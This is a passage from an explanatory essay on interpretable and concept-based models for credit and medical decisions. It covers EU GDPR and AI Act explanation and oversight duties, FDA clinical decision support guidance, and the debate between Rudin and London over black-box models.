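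It also leaves open whether the explanation of a decision is true. A separate right of access lets people check the data held about them, but a correct bank statement does not show that the lender applied the rule it claims to have used. If a company objects that the details are trade secrets or include other people's data, it must give the details to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A full trace and rulebook could be more useful to that authority than to the applicant, who mainly needs to know what to dispute.

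This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It may not apply if a loan officer actually makes the decision and only consults the model.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness (Annex III) and many medical devices (Annex I). Article 13, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations"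 of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Many of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed Articles 13 and 14:

| Provision | Credit assessment | Medical devices classed as high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency for users | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14, human oversight | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
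| Article 86, explanation for affected people | Unclear | Not covered unless Annex III also lists the system |

The amending law does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article seems to apply from 2 August 2026, the general date in the original Article 113 as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore doubtful whether a refused borrower can rely on Article 86 today.

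Many existing models may be exempt for longer, because the amended Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market when these rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that starts using a credit model in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could avoid these duties, but the GDPR would still apply.

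Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It mainly adds a right to explanation for decisions that a person makes based on a model's output, which the GDPR right may not cover. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case should also apply to Article 86. BEUC wants explanations that let people detect errors and discrimination. No single trace could reveal discrimination, because detecting it requires seeing how the model treats other applicants.

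A decision trace helps with the part of Article 14 on interpreting outputs, and editable concepts give people one way to override those outputs. It is less clear that a trace protects against automation bias, because in the email and sparrow experiments, seeing the concepts did not reliably help people catch the model's errors.

### Medical software that a doctor can check

In US medicine, readable reasoning can determine whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January.

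The software has to meet four criteria. One, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that it must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. A decision trace seems ideal for this. But another criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, and an overview by the CITI Program calls this a bright line.

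The knee model of Koh and colleagues computes its concepts from X-rays, so it would be a medical device even if its rules were fully readable. If a radiologist entered the ten findings herself and the software only applied a rule to them, it might qualify for the exclusion. This distinction makes sense for concept-based models, because a trace does not explain how the encoder found a bone spur. But a radiologist can look for the bone spur herself, so an image-based model is not necessarily harder to review than one that works from a long medical record.

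Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, software intended for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. This is reasonable, because a doctor treating a cardiac arrest does not have time to audit a decision trace. However, the guidance does not specify which decisions are time-critical.

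Software that meets all four criteria is exempt from device regulation, but this does not mean the FDA has found the software's advice to be good. The exemption leaves more of the checking to the doctor, who would have to notice a harmful rule such as the one about asthma.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for using readable models in such decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...* (2019), she objects to the common practice of using a black box and fitting an explanation to it afterwards. Her argument has roughly these steps:

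1. When a decision can seriously harm someone, people need to know how the model reached it. Otherwise they cannot find mistakes in the input, dispute the result or combine it with facts the model lacks.
2. An explanation fitted afterwards cannot be fully faithful. If it matched the black box completely, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the outputs, it is wrong about the other 10%, and even where the outputs match, the reasons may differ.
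3. A readable model is its own explanation, so this problem does not arise.
4. Readable models often need not be less accurate, especially on structured data with meaningful features.
5. Nobody should therefore use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

For the fourth step, Rudin compares COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, with a short list of rules learned from data. The rules use only age, sex and the number of prior offences, and they predict about as well as COMPAS on records from a county in Florida. She also argues more generally that many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be readable. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, though it doesn't guarantee that one will be found.

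One rule in the list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. Anyone can see that this rule treats men and women differently and object to it, which would be much harder with a secret formula, although being readable does not make the rule lawful or fair.

The third step is harder to defend for concept-based models. Age and prior offences have a meaning before any model uses them, whereas a neural network has to produce concepts such as "bone spur" or "unstable income". If the network has attached the wrong meaning to a concept, the model is not its own explanation, because it responds to something other than what a person reads. Rudin recognises that images are harder and points to networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, but a person still cannot see why such a network rated two pictures as similar.

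Incomplete concepts can undermine the fourth step. The strict bottleneck was far less accurate than the hybrid on the reduced bird dataset, although the knee model lost no accuracy. The fourth step therefore depends on the task, and someone has to test it for each task.

Rudin's conclusion covers only cases where a readable model performs as well as an opaque one. The harder dispute is over what to do when it performs worse. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has often relied on treatments nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked. On this view, careful testing of accuracy and reliability matters more than an explanation, and insisting on a less accurate model could lead to avoidable deaths.

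London's argument is persuasive for a diagnosis that doctors can later confirm or refute. It is much weaker for credit, because a lender must give an accurate reason for its decision even when its prediction is correct. A lender's data, such as income and debt, also tend to have clear meanings. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for credit, as long as the lender does not replace those data with vague concepts scored by a neural network.

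### Tests on old records and use on real cases

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a credit model from Rudin's own group that is similar in design to a concept-based model. It combines related features into subscales with recognisable meanings, then combines the subscales into an overall risk. On home-equity credit line data that the scoring company FICO had released for a competition, the model was as accurate as the neural networks it was compared with. The test used records of closed cases, so no applicant received a decision or an explanation from the model.

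Most of the medical studies described earlier, including those on knee X-rays and pneumonia, are retrospective tests. Such tests can measure accuracy, but they cannot show whether a doctor would have treated a patient differently after reading a trace, or whether an applicant could have overturned a wrong credit refusal. The clinicians in Furby and colleagues' experiment did work with a concept-based model, but they did not treat patients.

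Doctors and lenders have long used readable rules. Doctors at a Stanford cancer clinic began using the rule-based adviser ONCOCIN in 1981, and lenders have relied for decades on scorecards, which add up points for each answer or record. These systems are good evidence that institutions can work with explicit rules. But because people or databases supply the facts, they are not evidence that a neural network can supply the concepts reliably.

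No well-known study has measured the results of using a model with a neural concept encoder and readable rules to make or support real medical or credit decisions. Some lenders or hospitals may use such models without publishing anything about them. To show a benefit, a study would have to compare real decisions made with and without decision traces, and count the wrong refusals that applicants overturned or the treatment errors that doctors caught. It would also have to count the correct decisions that people changed for the worse.
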